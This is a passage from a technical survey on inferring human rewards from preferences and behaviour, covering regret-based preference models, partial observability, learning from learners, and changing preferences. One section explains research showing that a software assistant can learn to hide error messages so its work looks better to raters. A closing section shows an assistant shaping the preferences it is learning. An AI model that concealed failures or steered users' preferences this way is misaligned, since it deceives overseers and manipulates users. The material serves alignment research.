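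The difference is the shortfall defined earlier, added up over the steps of the segment. Knox and colleagues call it regret, which has another meaning in this report. They tested both rules on people who had learned to play a delivery game, where reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep lost 50. After excluding those who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

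| Rule | Average prediction loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Shortfall | 0.57 | 57% |

The shortfall rule fits the human preferences better than the summed-reward rule, though neither predicts individual choices well. The comparison was fair to the summed-reward rule, since Knox and colleagues collected part of the data to improve learning with that rule. Both rules led to nearly optimal policies when there were many human preferences to learn from, but the shortfall rule did so more often when there were few. The game had no random events, so the results do not show whether people give credit for lucky gambles.

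In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues worked out what a learner infers if it assumes summed reward but raters judge by shortfall. The learner looks for a number for each step such that the totals explain the preferences. The numbers that do so are the negative shortfalls, known as the *optimal advantage*:

A⋆(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s),

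where V⋆(s) is the best expected return from state s. The cyclist's inferred reward would be −0.45 for riding to the park, −7.5 for the car lane and 0 for everything else. The returns are then −0.45 through the park, 0 by the cycle lane and −6.75 by the car lane. Each is exactly 2.25 below its true value, so the ranking is unchanged.

This holds in general. Writing out Q⋆ shows that A⋆(s, a) is the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV⋆(s′) − V⋆(s) over the possible next states s′, so A⋆ is the true reward after potential shaping with V⋆ and next-state redistribution. Knox and colleagues prove that the optimal policies stay the same, and Skalse and Abate's theorem on policy orderings implies that the ranking of all other policies does too. The STARC distance between A⋆ and the true reward is 0.

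The inferred reward does not preserve the ranking of outcomes. In the gamble with a win of 11 and a loss of 10, the risky action is the better decision, so it has a shortfall of 0 whether it wins or loses. The inferred reward is therefore 0 for both outcomes and −0.5 for the safe one. This reward would lead a machine to the right action, but it does not rank winning above losing. The inferred reward also depends on the environment. If roadworks swapped the cyclist's two exits from home, a reward attached to her old turns would send her to the park instead of the bridge.

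The exact result also requires the right additive constant, which comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine because they don't change if the learner adds the same amount to the reward for every step. This constant doesn't affect the best policy when all tasks last equally long, but it can when the agent controls when a task ends. On the grid, adding 2 per step changes the reward for each step from −1 to 1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

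Knox and colleagues examined this problem in 90 small gridworlds. If the learned function gives some loop a positive total, a machine that maximizes the total will go around it endlessly. If every loop has a negative total, the machine will end the task, even when it should continue. They compared maximizing the total with taking the highest-scoring action in each state, which does not depend on the constant. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Training on segments that continue past the end of the task, where every further step is worth 0, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

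The same analysis suggests why RLHF works for chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximize the score of its next response, as if the conversation ended there. This is correct if the score is an optimal advantage, which already includes the response's effect on the rest of the conversation, but it looks shortsighted if the score is a reward. For the score to be an optimal advantage, raters have to be able to judge that effect from a single response.

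### Raters who see only part of what happened

An AI system may do much of its work where raters can't see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models raters who see only some of what happened, form beliefs about the rest, and compare the expected returns under those beliefs. If the learner assumes the raters saw everything, it infers how good each outcome looks to them instead of how good it is.

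One of their examples is a software assistant that can hide error messages. In a similar case, suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. When the log is empty, raters think there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it didn't try, so they value an empty log at −1.2.

| Policy | True return | Apparent return |
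|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.4 |
| Do not install | 0 | −1.2 |

Because of this mismatch, the inferred reward is higher for an assistant that hides errors than for one that shows them. This would change only if raters thought an empty log had more than an 83% chance of concealing a failure. The inferred reward also ranks hidden failures above visible ones, although hidden failures are worse.

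Lang and colleagues prove that such mistakes take one of two forms, provided that what happened fully determines what raters see. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better than the truly best one because raters overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, the policy gives up true return so that raters underestimate it less, for example by filling the log with details that nobody wants. The proof uses the fact that apparent return minus true return equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The learned policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for the learned policy. Its average overestimation must therefore be higher than the best policy's, or its average underestimation lower. The result also applies to DPO.

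A learner that knows what raters see and believe can do better, but some ambiguity may remain. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Their choices reveal only an average of the two outcomes' values, so a learner could still infer a very high reward for success with errors suppressed. In four simulated cases, Lang and colleagues found that accounting for the raters' beliefs led to the best policy three times, while the standard method never did. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the data did not determine the answer.

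When no such ambiguity remains, Lang and colleagues prove that a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. The bound is proportional to the belief error and to the size of the true returns, and it also limits regret. Halving every reward halves the bound, so weak preferences are not at special risk here, unlike with the cyclist's fixed habit of favoring juice. But the size of the returns includes returns that depend only on luck, which don't affect which policy is better. An error that is small relative to the returns can therefore still change the ranking of policies.

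Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a related error in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, published in June. Their raters compare expected rewards according to Bradley-Terry, using the correct probabilities for whatever is hidden. The learner estimates those probabilities from an imperfect model of how the environment works. Errors from the model could build up over time, so Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the effect of the environment's past fades quickly enough to limit this buildup.

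The resulting bound on the error in the reward parameters has three parts. The first comes from limited data and shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The other two come from the belief error and from a correction that keeps the estimate stable, and more comparisons do not reduce them. Together they grow with the square root of the belief error, so the learner must cut the belief error to a quarter to halve them.

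The first two parts are also divided by a constant ρ, the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take. This is the quantity that made strong preferences fragile above. If the feature vectors and the reward parameters have length at most 1, 1/ρ is about 9.5 for a one-step task. For a ten-step task, two trajectories can differ in return by up to 20, and 1/ρ is about 485 million. The bound shows how the error scales, but for tasks of even moderate length it is far too loose to give a useful numerical limit. Like the bound by Hong and colleagues, it also allows a weak preference to come out reversed.

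## A person still finding out what they like

Someone trying a new café may not know yet which drink she will like best. Her tastes may be stable, but she has to discover them, and her early orders are partly guesses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Gould and Russell, asks what an observer can infer from such a person. Her true reward R⋆ is fixed. She sees the reward for each action she takes, while the observer (the algorithm that infers her reward) sees only the actions. Hong and colleagues' Lunar Lander test included demonstrators who were still in training, but each one's policy was frozen. Here the policy changes while the observer watches. (The café calculations in this part do not come from the works cited.)

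### Two models of a person who is learning

The simplest setting has one state, and the person picks an action in each of T rounds. She is *no-regret* if

T × (reward of the best action) − (total reward she earned) ≤ f(T),

where f(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows. Regret in this name means what her own choices cost her, not what a machine loses by optimizing the wrong reward. If f(T) = √T, she loses at most 100 over 10,000 drinks, or 0.01 per drink.

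In the other model, her choices in round t are Boltzmann-rational for her current estimate Eₜ of the reward instead of for R⋆ itself. Her estimates can be badly wrong at first, but their errors must add up slowly:

Σ (largest error in Eₜ for any action) ≤ f(T),

where f(T) grows no faster than T^α for some α below 1.

Almost nobody fits both models, because β stays fixed, while a no-regret person has to stop choosing worse drinks almost entirely. With the usual values of 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for juice, and β = 1, she passes up tea on a third of mornings even when she knows her tastes perfectly. She therefore loses an average of 0.42 in reward each morning, however long she continues.

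### What the observer can recover

Before each round, the observer estimates the reward, R̂ₜ, from the choices so far. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the error in three ways and add it up over the rounds. In the table, "guarantee" means that the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average error goes to zero.

| Measure of error | No-regret person | Boltzmann person |
|---|---|---|
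| *Best-response distance*: the true reward lost by taking the action that R̂ₜ ranks first | Guarantee | Conjecture |
| KL divergence between the Boltzmann policies for R̂ₜ and R⋆ | Impossible | Conjecture |
| Largest error in the value of any action | Impossible | Guarantee |

The paper gives the same entries for tasks with several states. It also shows that naming a reward every round is not much harder than naming one at the end. For example, under the last measure, an observer can average its predictions to get a single reward with the same guarantee.

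The guarantee for a no-regret person has a short proof. The observer predicts that whatever she ordered last is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. A machine that optimizes this prediction repeats her last order, so it loses what she lost, one round later. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first round adds at most 1 to the loss, so the total loss is at most 1 + f(T).

This observer learns nothing about the other drinks, and no observer can do better in general. Suppose she orders tea every morning from the start. She might value all three drinks at 1/3, or she might value tea at 1 and the others at 0. Ordering tea is optimal in both cases, so the observer sees the same data and makes the same predictions. The two rewards are 0.82 apart in Euclidean distance, so by the triangle inequality the observer's total error is at least 0.41 × T for one of them, however long it watches. The observer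 also can't match her Boltzmann policy in both cases, because the probability of tea under that policy is a third for the first reward and 58% for the second.

With several states, the paper applies the copying argument to each state separately and bounds the loss by the number of states plus f(T). This bound fails if a choice can't be undone. Suppose her first choice permanently commits her to one of two jobs, one worth 1 a day and the other 0. She takes the good job, so she has no regret. The observer must predict her first choice before seeing it. If it guesses wrong, a policy that follows its predictions ends up in the bad job and loses 1 every day, although the bound allows a total loss of only 3. The result therefore needs a further assumption about whether mistakes can be undone.

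### The bound from averaging every choice

A Boltzmann person keeps ordering every drink, so the observer can learn more from her choices. It can pool them all, as if she had never been learning. It computes the share pₜ(a) of each action a among her first t choices, takes the logarithm, divides by β and subtracts the mean over actions. The observer must know β, and the true values must also be shifted to have mean zero.

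The error bound compares pₜ with p⋆, the Boltzmann policy for her true reward. It also uses p̄ₜ, the average of the policies she followed.

1. *Sampling.* The shares pₜ differ from p̄ₜ only by chance. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits such differences even when the probabilities change from round to round. With probability at least 1 − δ, no share is ever off by more than √(2 log(2|A|T/δ)/t), where |A| is the number of actions and T is the total number of choices.
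2. *Her learning.* If no estimated value is off by more than e, no Boltzmann probability is off by more than βe/2. Her errors up to round t add up to at most f(t), so p̄ₜ is within (β/2) × f(t)/t of p⋆.
3. *From shares to values.* Let κ (kappa) be the smallest probability that either pₜ or p⋆ gives to any action. The slope of the logarithm is 1/p, so an error in a share grows by a factor of at most 1/κ. Subtracting the mean can double it, and dividing by β puts it on the scale of the reward.

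Together, these steps show that no inferred value is off by more than

(2/(βκ)) √(2 log(2|A|T/δ)/t) + (1/κ) × f(t)/t.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues sum this over every round after she has tried each action at least once. If f(t) = √t and κ stays away from zero, the total grows like √T, up to a logarithmic factor.

For the three drinks with β = 1, κ is the probability of choosing juice, about 0.09. The table evaluates the bound at t = T with δ = 0.05 and f(t) = √t. The last column gives the standard deviation, due to sampling, of the inferred value of juice, which is a more realistic guide to the error than the bound.

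| Choices observed | Sampling term | Learning term | Typical sampling error for juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

After 10,000 choices, the bound is still too loose to guarantee that tea ranks above coffee. That guarantee requires an error below 0.5, which takes about 75,000 choices. The bound is much looser when preferences are strong. If neighboring drinks differed by 3 instead of 1, κ would be 0.0024, and the sampling term after 10,000 choices would be 45.

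### Why early mistakes fade

The learning term shrinks as the data grow because a person who converges makes only a limited total error. Suppose she swaps the values of tea and coffee for her first 100 mornings, valuing coffee at 3 and tea at 2, and then corrects herself. Without sampling error, the observer would infer the following from the pooled choices.

| Mornings observed | Inferred value of tea minus coffee |
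|---|---|
| 100 | −1.00 |
| 200 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

The true difference is 1. After 10,000 mornings, her errors add up to 100, which is √10,000, so the learning term in the bound is again 0.11. The actual error in any drink's value is less than 0.014.

The observer doesn't need to know how she learns or when she stopped being confused. An observer that did know could discard the first 100 mornings and avoid the error. But the proof assumes that her estimates converge, even for drinks she rarely orders. If her preferences never settled, f(t)/t would not have to shrink, and more data would not help.

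The paper leaves open whether its results carry over to rewards that vary by chance, such as coffee from a café that sometimes burns it. The averaging bound carries over if the person's estimates of the average rewards still converge, since the proof doesn't depend on how she forms them. That condition is harder to meet when rewards vary, because a person who gives up on coffee after one burnt cup may never correct her low estimate of it.

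When there are several states, the observer uses the same method in each one to infer its action values Q⋆. The bound gives less weight to errors in states the person has rarely visited.

### What remains a conjecture

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that, for a Boltzmann person in one state, some algorithm keeps the total KL divergence below a constant times β√(|A|T). They conjecture a similar bound for several states, which also depends on the number of states.

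The averaging bound gives part of this, although the paper lists these cases as open. If no inferred value is off by more than e, the action ranked first is at most 2e worse than the best one, and the KL divergence is at most 2βe. Both totals therefore grow more slowly than T as long as κ stays away from zero. Whether the dependence on κ can be removed is still open. With three actions and rewards between 0 and 1, 1/κ can be at least 44,000 when β = 10, while the conjectured bound grows only in proportion to β.

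The paper also states that a bound on the total KL divergence gives a bound of the same order on the reward lost. Its proof supports only a weaker result, in which the loss can grow like the square root of the product of T and the total divergence. The stronger bound can fail when preferences are weak. For example, if tea is worth 0.1 more than coffee and the observer ranks coffee very slightly higher, the divergence is only 0.00125 per morning, but serving coffee loses 0.1.

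### Earlier work on observing learners

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that when Russell introduced IRL to AI researchers in 1998, he asked whether an observer could determine the reward while the demonstrator was still learning, rather than afterwards.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a machine that helps a person who is still learning what she likes in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. She asks for an option, the machine decides which one she gets, and only she sees the reward. If she already knows her tastes but sometimes asks for the wrong option, a machine that always picks her most frequent request makes a limited number of mistakes on average. But if she is still learning and always asks for whatever has looked best so far, the two can get stuck on an inferior option, because she never gets the evidence that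 would change her mind.

Chan and colleagues also ran simulations with 50 rounds and four options that succeed or fail. One simulated person usually asked for the option with the best record so far. A machine with the right model of her raised her total reward by 2.13, while one that assumed she already knew her tastes lowered it by 3.95. A third machine modeled her as learning, but by the wrong method, and lowered her total reward by 2.18. It assumed she used Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best.

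Good learners were not always the easiest to help. The simple strategy of repeating an option after a success and switching after a failure performs poorly alone. But each request reveals whether the last round succeeded, and the machine can use that information to perform as well as the best possible learner.

Other researchers inferred rewards from the direction in which a learner improves. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assumed that the observed agent's policy improves over time, and looked for the reward under which the changes are improvements. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assumed that the agent adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its expected return fastest, so each adjustment gives information about the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary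 Learning Agents* (2024) also assumes that the observer knows the size of the agent's steps. These assumptions suit a learning algorithm better than a person who is still finding out what they like.

Guo and colleagues showed how much an observer gains from knowing exactly how a person learns. In *successive elimination*, a person tries all remaining options in turn and drops one when its average falls clearly behind. An observer can infer how much worse that option is from when she drops it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds planned, dropping juice after 100 cups implies a gap of about 0.86 between juice and the best drink, and dropping it after 500 cups implies a gap of about 0.38. Their estimates become exact in the limit, even though successive elimination is a no-regret method.

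This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which covers observers that know only that the person is no-regret. Guo and colleagues give the example of a person who tries options at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best one. She is no-regret, but an observer can't tell from her choices how much worse the other options were.

They also prove a lower bound on the error that holds even when the observer knows the method. If the person tries an inferior option n times on average, the worst-case error in its estimated value is at least 1/(16√n). Halving this bound takes four times as many tries, so people who rarely try inferior options are harder to learn from.

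### Inferring current beliefs, or paying for information

Two lines of later work avoid the impossibility result by changing the problem. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026), one of these, aims to recover what the person currently believes instead of her true reward. Her choice probabilities are assumed to depend on her estimate of each option's value and on how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty depends on how often she has tried the option, so an observer who knows her initial uncertainty and the noise in the rewards can calculate it. The observer can then work backwards from her choice probabilities to the differences between her estimated values.

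This requires a good estimate of those probabilities, for example from a batch of choices in which she doesn't update her beliefs. The inference again becomes unreliable once she chooses one option almost every time, so Petriconi and colleagues use only rounds in which both the chosen option and her overall favorite still have a substantial probability. In their simulations, such rounds became rare as the learners settled on a favorite.

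An observer who can pay the person can recover her full reward, up to a constant, even if she is an arbitrary no-regret learner. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the observer lowers the payment for actions she takes often and raises it for those she avoids. The payments balance only when they cancel the differences in her values. If she values tea, coffee and juice at 3, 2 and 1, the balancing payments could be 0, 1 and 2. She can't hide how much she values juice by always ordering tea, because she would lose out by ignoring juice once the payment for it was high enough.

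A learner's choices also depend on past payments, so looking for the exact payment at which she switches would not work. Zhang and colleagues instead use the average payment over many rounds. The number of rounds needed to reach precision ε grows as 1/ε². Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, keep this rate, but for one person with M actions, their bound grows in proportion to M instead of M³. They also extend the method to games with several stages, where the observer sees only the moves actually played.

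## Preferences that keep changing

The cyclist may know exactly what she likes and later come to like something else. When tea was her favorite, she knew it, so she differs from someone still discovering their tastes. She also differs from a hyperbolic discounter, whose choices reverse while the rewards stay fixed. None of the bounds above was designed for a reward that changes over time, but some of them still apply to her.

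One example runs through this part. Her old reward was 1 for tea, 0 for coffee and −1 for juice, and her new reward is 0 for tea, 1 for coffee and −1 for juice. She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 throughout, and the learner knows this. (Except where a work is named, the calculations and derivations in this part do not come from the works cited.)

### Which reward counts as the true one

An error bound compares the inferred reward with the true one, but a person whose preferences change has had several true rewards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Even if the assistant inferred both preferences perfectly, it would still need a way to decide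 which one to act on.

In the drinks example, the choice of standard determines what a machine should serve.

| Standard | Reward (tea, coffee, juice) | Drink to serve |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward | 1, 0, −1 | Tea |
| Current reward | 0, 1, −1 | Coffee |
| Average of the two | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | Tea or coffee |
| Whole sequence | Each reward in its own period | Tea, then coffee |

Under the last standard, no single inferred reward can be accurate. The old and new rewards are 60 degrees apart, so any one reward is at least 30 degrees (a STARC distance of 0.26) from one of them.

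The average makes most sense when preferences fluctuate around a stable level. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, by Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, studies a similar case with several teachers whose rewards are random variations on one underlying reward. It shows that a learner can find an approximately optimal policy by matching the teachers' feature expectations, which are the average totals of the features that determine the reward. This result is about the policy, which can be good even if the inferred reward is inaccurate. It also would not help with a lasting change from tea to coffee, because the average would have no stable level to estimate.

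People usually infer a reward to guide future actions, so the rest of this discussion treats the current reward as the true one until the assistant itself starts to change it.

### Pooled behavior mixes several policies

A learner that pools its data fits one reward to everything the person did. If a share w of her choices dates from before the change, the learner sees the policy

w × (old policy) + (1 − w) × (new policy).

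With unlimited data, it infers the following.

| Share of old data | Share of tea, coffee, juice | Inferred reward | STARC distance from the current reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.5%, 66.5%, 9.0% | 0, 1, −1 | 0 |
| 10% | 28.7%, 62.3%, 9.0% | 0.13, 0.90, −1.03 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 45.5%, 45.5%, 9.0% | 0.54, 0.54, −1.08 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 62.3%, 28.7%, 9.0% | 0.90, 0.13, −1.03 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 1, 0, −1 | 0.50 |

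Once more than half of the data is old, a machine that serves the top-ranked drink will serve her tea. She then loses 1 unit of reward each time, which is half the difference in reward between her best and worst drinks.

The inferred rewards in the table are close to the average of her old and new rewards, weighted by the amount of data from each period. With 90% old data, the distance from that average is 0.01. They are not always this close, because pooling averages the shares of her choices rather than their logarithms. If both rewards were five times as strong, the distance would be 0.11.

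When there are several states, the mixture of old and new data can differ between them. Suppose the cyclist rode through the park on 90 of 100 mornings before her tastes changed, and on 10 of 100 mornings afterwards. Half of all the data is old, but 90% of the data from the park gate is old. The learner's inferences about the lake path and the woodland path therefore mostly reflect her old tastes. People tend to avoid what they have stopped liking, so the learner gets little new evidence about it.

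As with the half-asleep cyclist, the inferred reward reproduces the pooled choices exactly, so the fit can't reveal that the model is wrong, but the order of the choices can. Tea falls from 66.5% of her choices in the first period to 24.5% in the second. With 100 mornings in each period, that drop is more than six times its standard error.

### A definition that allows for a history

Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness does not cover pooled data from a person whose preferences have changed, because her pooled policy depends on more than one reward. Two people can both have the reward (0, 1, −1) today but have different pooled policies because one of them used to prefer tea, so no single function g from rewards to policies describes them both.

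One repair is to require robustness to every history in a chosen set, where a history is a sequence of rewards that ends with the current one. The learner's model f is ε-robust to this set if, whenever the learner uses f to infer a reward R̂ from the pooled behavior that one of these histories produces, R̂ is within ε of that history's last reward.

If we pick one allowed history ending in each current reward, and let g map each reward to the pooled policy for its history, then g is an ordinary behavioral model. The model f must satisfy condition 1 of the original definition for every g built this way. By the exact condition for the Boltzmann and entropy models, the person's pooled behavior must then always look like that of someone with a constant reward within ε of her current one.

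If the set allows every history, no useful guarantee is possible. Suppose 90% of the data comes from a time when her reward was (0, −1, 1), the exact opposite of what it is now. The inferred reward is then 0.997 away from the current one, and the distance approaches 1 as the share of old data grows. A useful guarantee therefore requires a limit on how much the person's reward has changed or on how much of the data is old.

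Pooling does little damage if only the strength of her preferences changes and not their direction. It then has the same effect as a varying inverse temperature, which leaves her favorite drink ranked first.

### What the KL bound guarantees

Hong and colleagues' bound on the squared error, (2/c) K(θ⋆), depends on how far the person's behavior is from the model's prediction for her true reward. The cause of the difference doesn't matter, so the bound can cover drifting preferences. In that case, the pooled policy replaces the person's policy in the formula, and θ⋆ is her current reward.

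When half the data is old, the KL divergence of the pooled policy from the predicted one is 0.109. The curvature c is at least 0.119 everywhere between the current reward and the inferred one. The squared error is therefore at most 2 × 0.109/0.119, or about 1.8, and its actual value is 0.51.

Calculating this bound requires the pooled policy, but two further steps give a bound that depends only on how much her reward has changed.

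1. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence of a mixture is at most the average divergence of its parts. Her old policy has a divergence of 0.42 and her new one has none, which averages to 0.21. The bound on the squared error rises to about 3.5.
2. For one choice with β = 1, the divergence between the policies for two rewards is at most a quarter of the squared distance between the rewards. The squared error is therefore at most 1/(2c) times the *mean squared drift*, the average over the data of the squared distance between her reward at the time and her reward now.

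The squared distance between her old and new rewards is 2, so the mean squared drift is 1 when half of the data is old. The bound is then about 4.2, eight times the actual error.

As before, a guarantee about the ranking also depends on how strong her preferences are. For the STARC distance to stay within 0.1, the error can be at most 19.9% of the length of her current reward, or 0.28. All rewards within 0.28 of hers have a curvature of at least 0.088. The bound therefore guarantees a STARC distance within 0.1 if the root-mean-square drift is at most 0.12, about 8% of the reward's length. In the example the drift is 1, far above this limit.

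The limit is cautious. With 10% old data, the root-mean-square drift is 0.45, but the STARC distance is only 0.06.

### What the averaging bound guarantees

The averaging bound in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* requires only a limit on the total distance between the rewards the agent acted on and the reward the observer wants to recover. That distance can come from changes in the agent's preferences as well as from mistakes.

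For each choice, the drift is the largest change in the value she gives any drink between then and now. If half of the data is old, the drift averages 0.5. The bound divides this average by κ, the probability of the least likely drink, which is 0.09. Drift therefore contributes about 5.6 to the bound, while the largest actual error in any drink's value is 0.54.

More data shrinks the sampling term, but the drift term stays at 5.6 as long as half the data is old. The drift term shrinks only if her preferences stop changing. If she switches to coffee after 1,000 mornings and never changes again, the old data makes up 10% of the total after 10,000 mornings and 1% after 100,000, so the STARC distance falls from 0.06 to 0.006. Error from drift that stops therefore shrinks with more data in the same way as error from early mistakes.

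### Why a small change in behavior is not enough

Limiting how much drift changes her behavior does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward when she is nearly indifferent, because no continuous model has such a guarantee there. Suppose her current reward is (0, 0.1, −0.1), and 10% of the data comes from when it was (1, 0, −1). Pooling the data raises the share of tea by 3.3 percentage points and lowers the shares of coffee and juice by 1.2 and 2.1 points. The inferred reward is (0.10, 0.07, −0.17), which ranks tea first, although she now prefers coffee. Its distance from the current reward is 0.31. When her preference for coffee was ten times as strong, the same amount of old data gave a distance of 0.06.

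With only two drinks, this kind of drift can reverse the ranking. A strong past preference can outweigh a weak current one even if little of the data comes from the past.

The bounds therefore cover drift that stays small relative to the strength of the current preferences, and drift that converges, so that outdated choices become a negligible part of the data. They don't cover a person whose preferences keep changing substantially. For such a person, collecting more behavior over a longer time can make the inferred reward worse.

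### Using only recent behavior

A learner can discard old data, but then it has less to learn from. Suppose the cyclist's value for coffee minus her value for tea rises steadily by v each morning, and the learner uses only the last W mornings. Those mornings are on average W/2 days old, so the inferred difference lags by about vW/2. While her choices stay near their current shares, random variation adds a variance of about 5.6/W. The total squared error,

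v²W²/4 + 5.6/W,

is smallest when W is the cube root of 11.2/v².

| Change in value per morning | Best number of mornings to use | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,038 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 224 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 48 | 0.42 |

When a person's preferences change steadily, more data cannot reduce the error in the inferred reward below a certain limit, because the extra data is too old to use. If the preferences change ten times as fast, that limit roughly doubles. Choosing a good window of recent data requires knowing roughly how fast they change.

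*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives the most detailed analysis of tracking a changing reward, though it uses a different kind of data. An observer watches agents that improve their settings by following the slope of the reward. It sees each setting they try and a noisy measurement of the slope there. The observer moves its own estimate along these slopes, giving more weight to those measured near its current estimate, and adds random noise. The estimate then spends more time where the reward is high, so the logarithm of how often it visits each setting describes the reward.

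To study tracking, Krishnamurthy lets the reward jump between a finite number of versions. Neither the agents nor the observer knows when it jumps. The result depends on how often the reward jumps compared with how fast the algorithm adapts.

- If the jumps are much slower, the algorithm in effect deals with a single reward.
- If the two speeds are similar, the algorithm's motion switches along with the reward.
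- If the jumps are much faster, the algorithm responds to an average of the versions, weighted by how much of the time each one applies in the long run.

The last case resembles pooling, but it gives an exact average. The slope of an average reward is the average of the slopes, whereas the choice probability under an average reward is not generally the average of the choice probabilities. That is why the reward inferred from pooled choices was 0.11 from the average reward in the example with strong preferences.

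Krishnamurthy's theorem describes the limit as the algorithm's steps become very small, and doesn't give the size of the error after a given amount of data. It also suits an adaptive radar, one of Krishnamurthy's main examples, better than a person, because an observer of the cyclist sees which drink she buys but not how her enjoyment would change with slightly more milk.

### Finding out when the reward changed

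If preferences change abruptly, a learner can divide the data into periods and fit a separate reward to each. A change-point method finds the best-fitting division into a given number of periods. It needs a separate fit for every possible start and end of a period, about 2,000 fits for 65 years of data divided by year. Dynamic programming then finds the best combination of periods without trying them all.

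The operator of the dam at Lake Como in northern Italy has to prevent floods on the shore, supply farms downstream and avoid running out of water in a drought. A single reward fitted to the dam's daily records from 1946 to 2010 gives these goals weights of 0.47, 0.34 and 0.19. Dividing the records into two periods and fitting a separate reward to each improves the fit considerably, and each further division helps less. But more periods always allow a better fit, so researchers have to decide how large an improvement must be to count as evidence that preferences changed.

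*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* allows the reward to switch even within a single trajectory. Its method learns the rewards and the probabilities of switching between them in each state. It uses expectation-maximization, alternating between estimating which reward produced each part of the behavior and refitting the rewards. The model could describe a driver who cares about speed on the highway and comfort in town, if the switches follow a regular pattern. It is less suited to preferences that drift in one direction.

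Economists can test whether someone's choices fit a fixed reward without a formula for how people make mistakes. Suppose tea costs 2 and coffee costs 1 in March, and the cyclist spends 9 on four teas and one coffee, when one tea and four coffees would cost 6. In June the prices are swapped, and she spends 9 on one tea and four coffees, when her March purchase would cost 6. She passes up the cheaper purchase both times, so no fixed reward that increases with every extra drink can explain both choices.

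Krishnamurthy presents the general result, Afriat's theorem. A fixed reward of this kind can explain a set of purchases exactly when no chain of them, short or long, contains such a contradiction. But the test can miss a real change in preferences. If tea had been cheap in March and coffee cheap in June, the same purchases would look like a sensible response to prices. The basic test also assumes that she never makes a mistake, although Krishnamurthy describes a statistical version for noisy data.

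Even clear evidence that behavior changed doesn't show that the reward changed. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure. If a quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, a learner may infer that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

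Benac and colleagues' method keeps one reward for all episodes and finds the smallest adjustments for each episode that make the recorded actions look nearly optimal. The size of the adjustments indicates how much relevant information may be missing. They tested the method on navigation tasks, a simulator of cancer treatment and intensive care records. However, a reward with a separate adjustment for each episode has the same mathematical form as a reward that changes between episodes, so the method can measure the amount of variation but cannot determine whether it comes from missing information or changing goals.

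Whether the learner should keep its old data depends on why the person's choices changed. The cyclist might have switched from tea to coffee because her tastes changed, in which case the learner should discard the old data. The data might instead have begun in winter, when she drinks tea because of the cold. The learner should then keep the old data and record the temperature, so that it doesn't serve her coffee on the next cold morning.

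### When the assistant changes the preferences

So far, the learner has only observed human behavior. An assistant that acts on what it infers can also change the preferences it is trying to learn.

Suppose the cyclist would value coffee at 0.2 more than tea if left alone. An assistant serves her either coffee or tea at breakfast, which raises the value she places on that drink by 0.5. She buys her own drinks for the rest of the day, and the assistant learns from those purchases using the correct Boltzmann model with β = 1.

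| Assistant's first guess | Drink served | Her resulting preference | Share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea is better | Tea | Tea ahead by 0.3 | 57% tea |
| Coffee is better | Coffee | Coffee ahead by 0.7 | 67% coffee |

In both cases, the assistant correctly infers her current reward from her purchases, so the STARC distance is 0. But the two inferred rewards rank the drinks in opposite orders, and the assistant's first guess determined which reward she ended up with.

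The equation that describes inference has changed. Instead of f(R̂) = g(R⋆), with g fixed in advance, the learner now solves

f(R̂) = g(R⋆, R̂),

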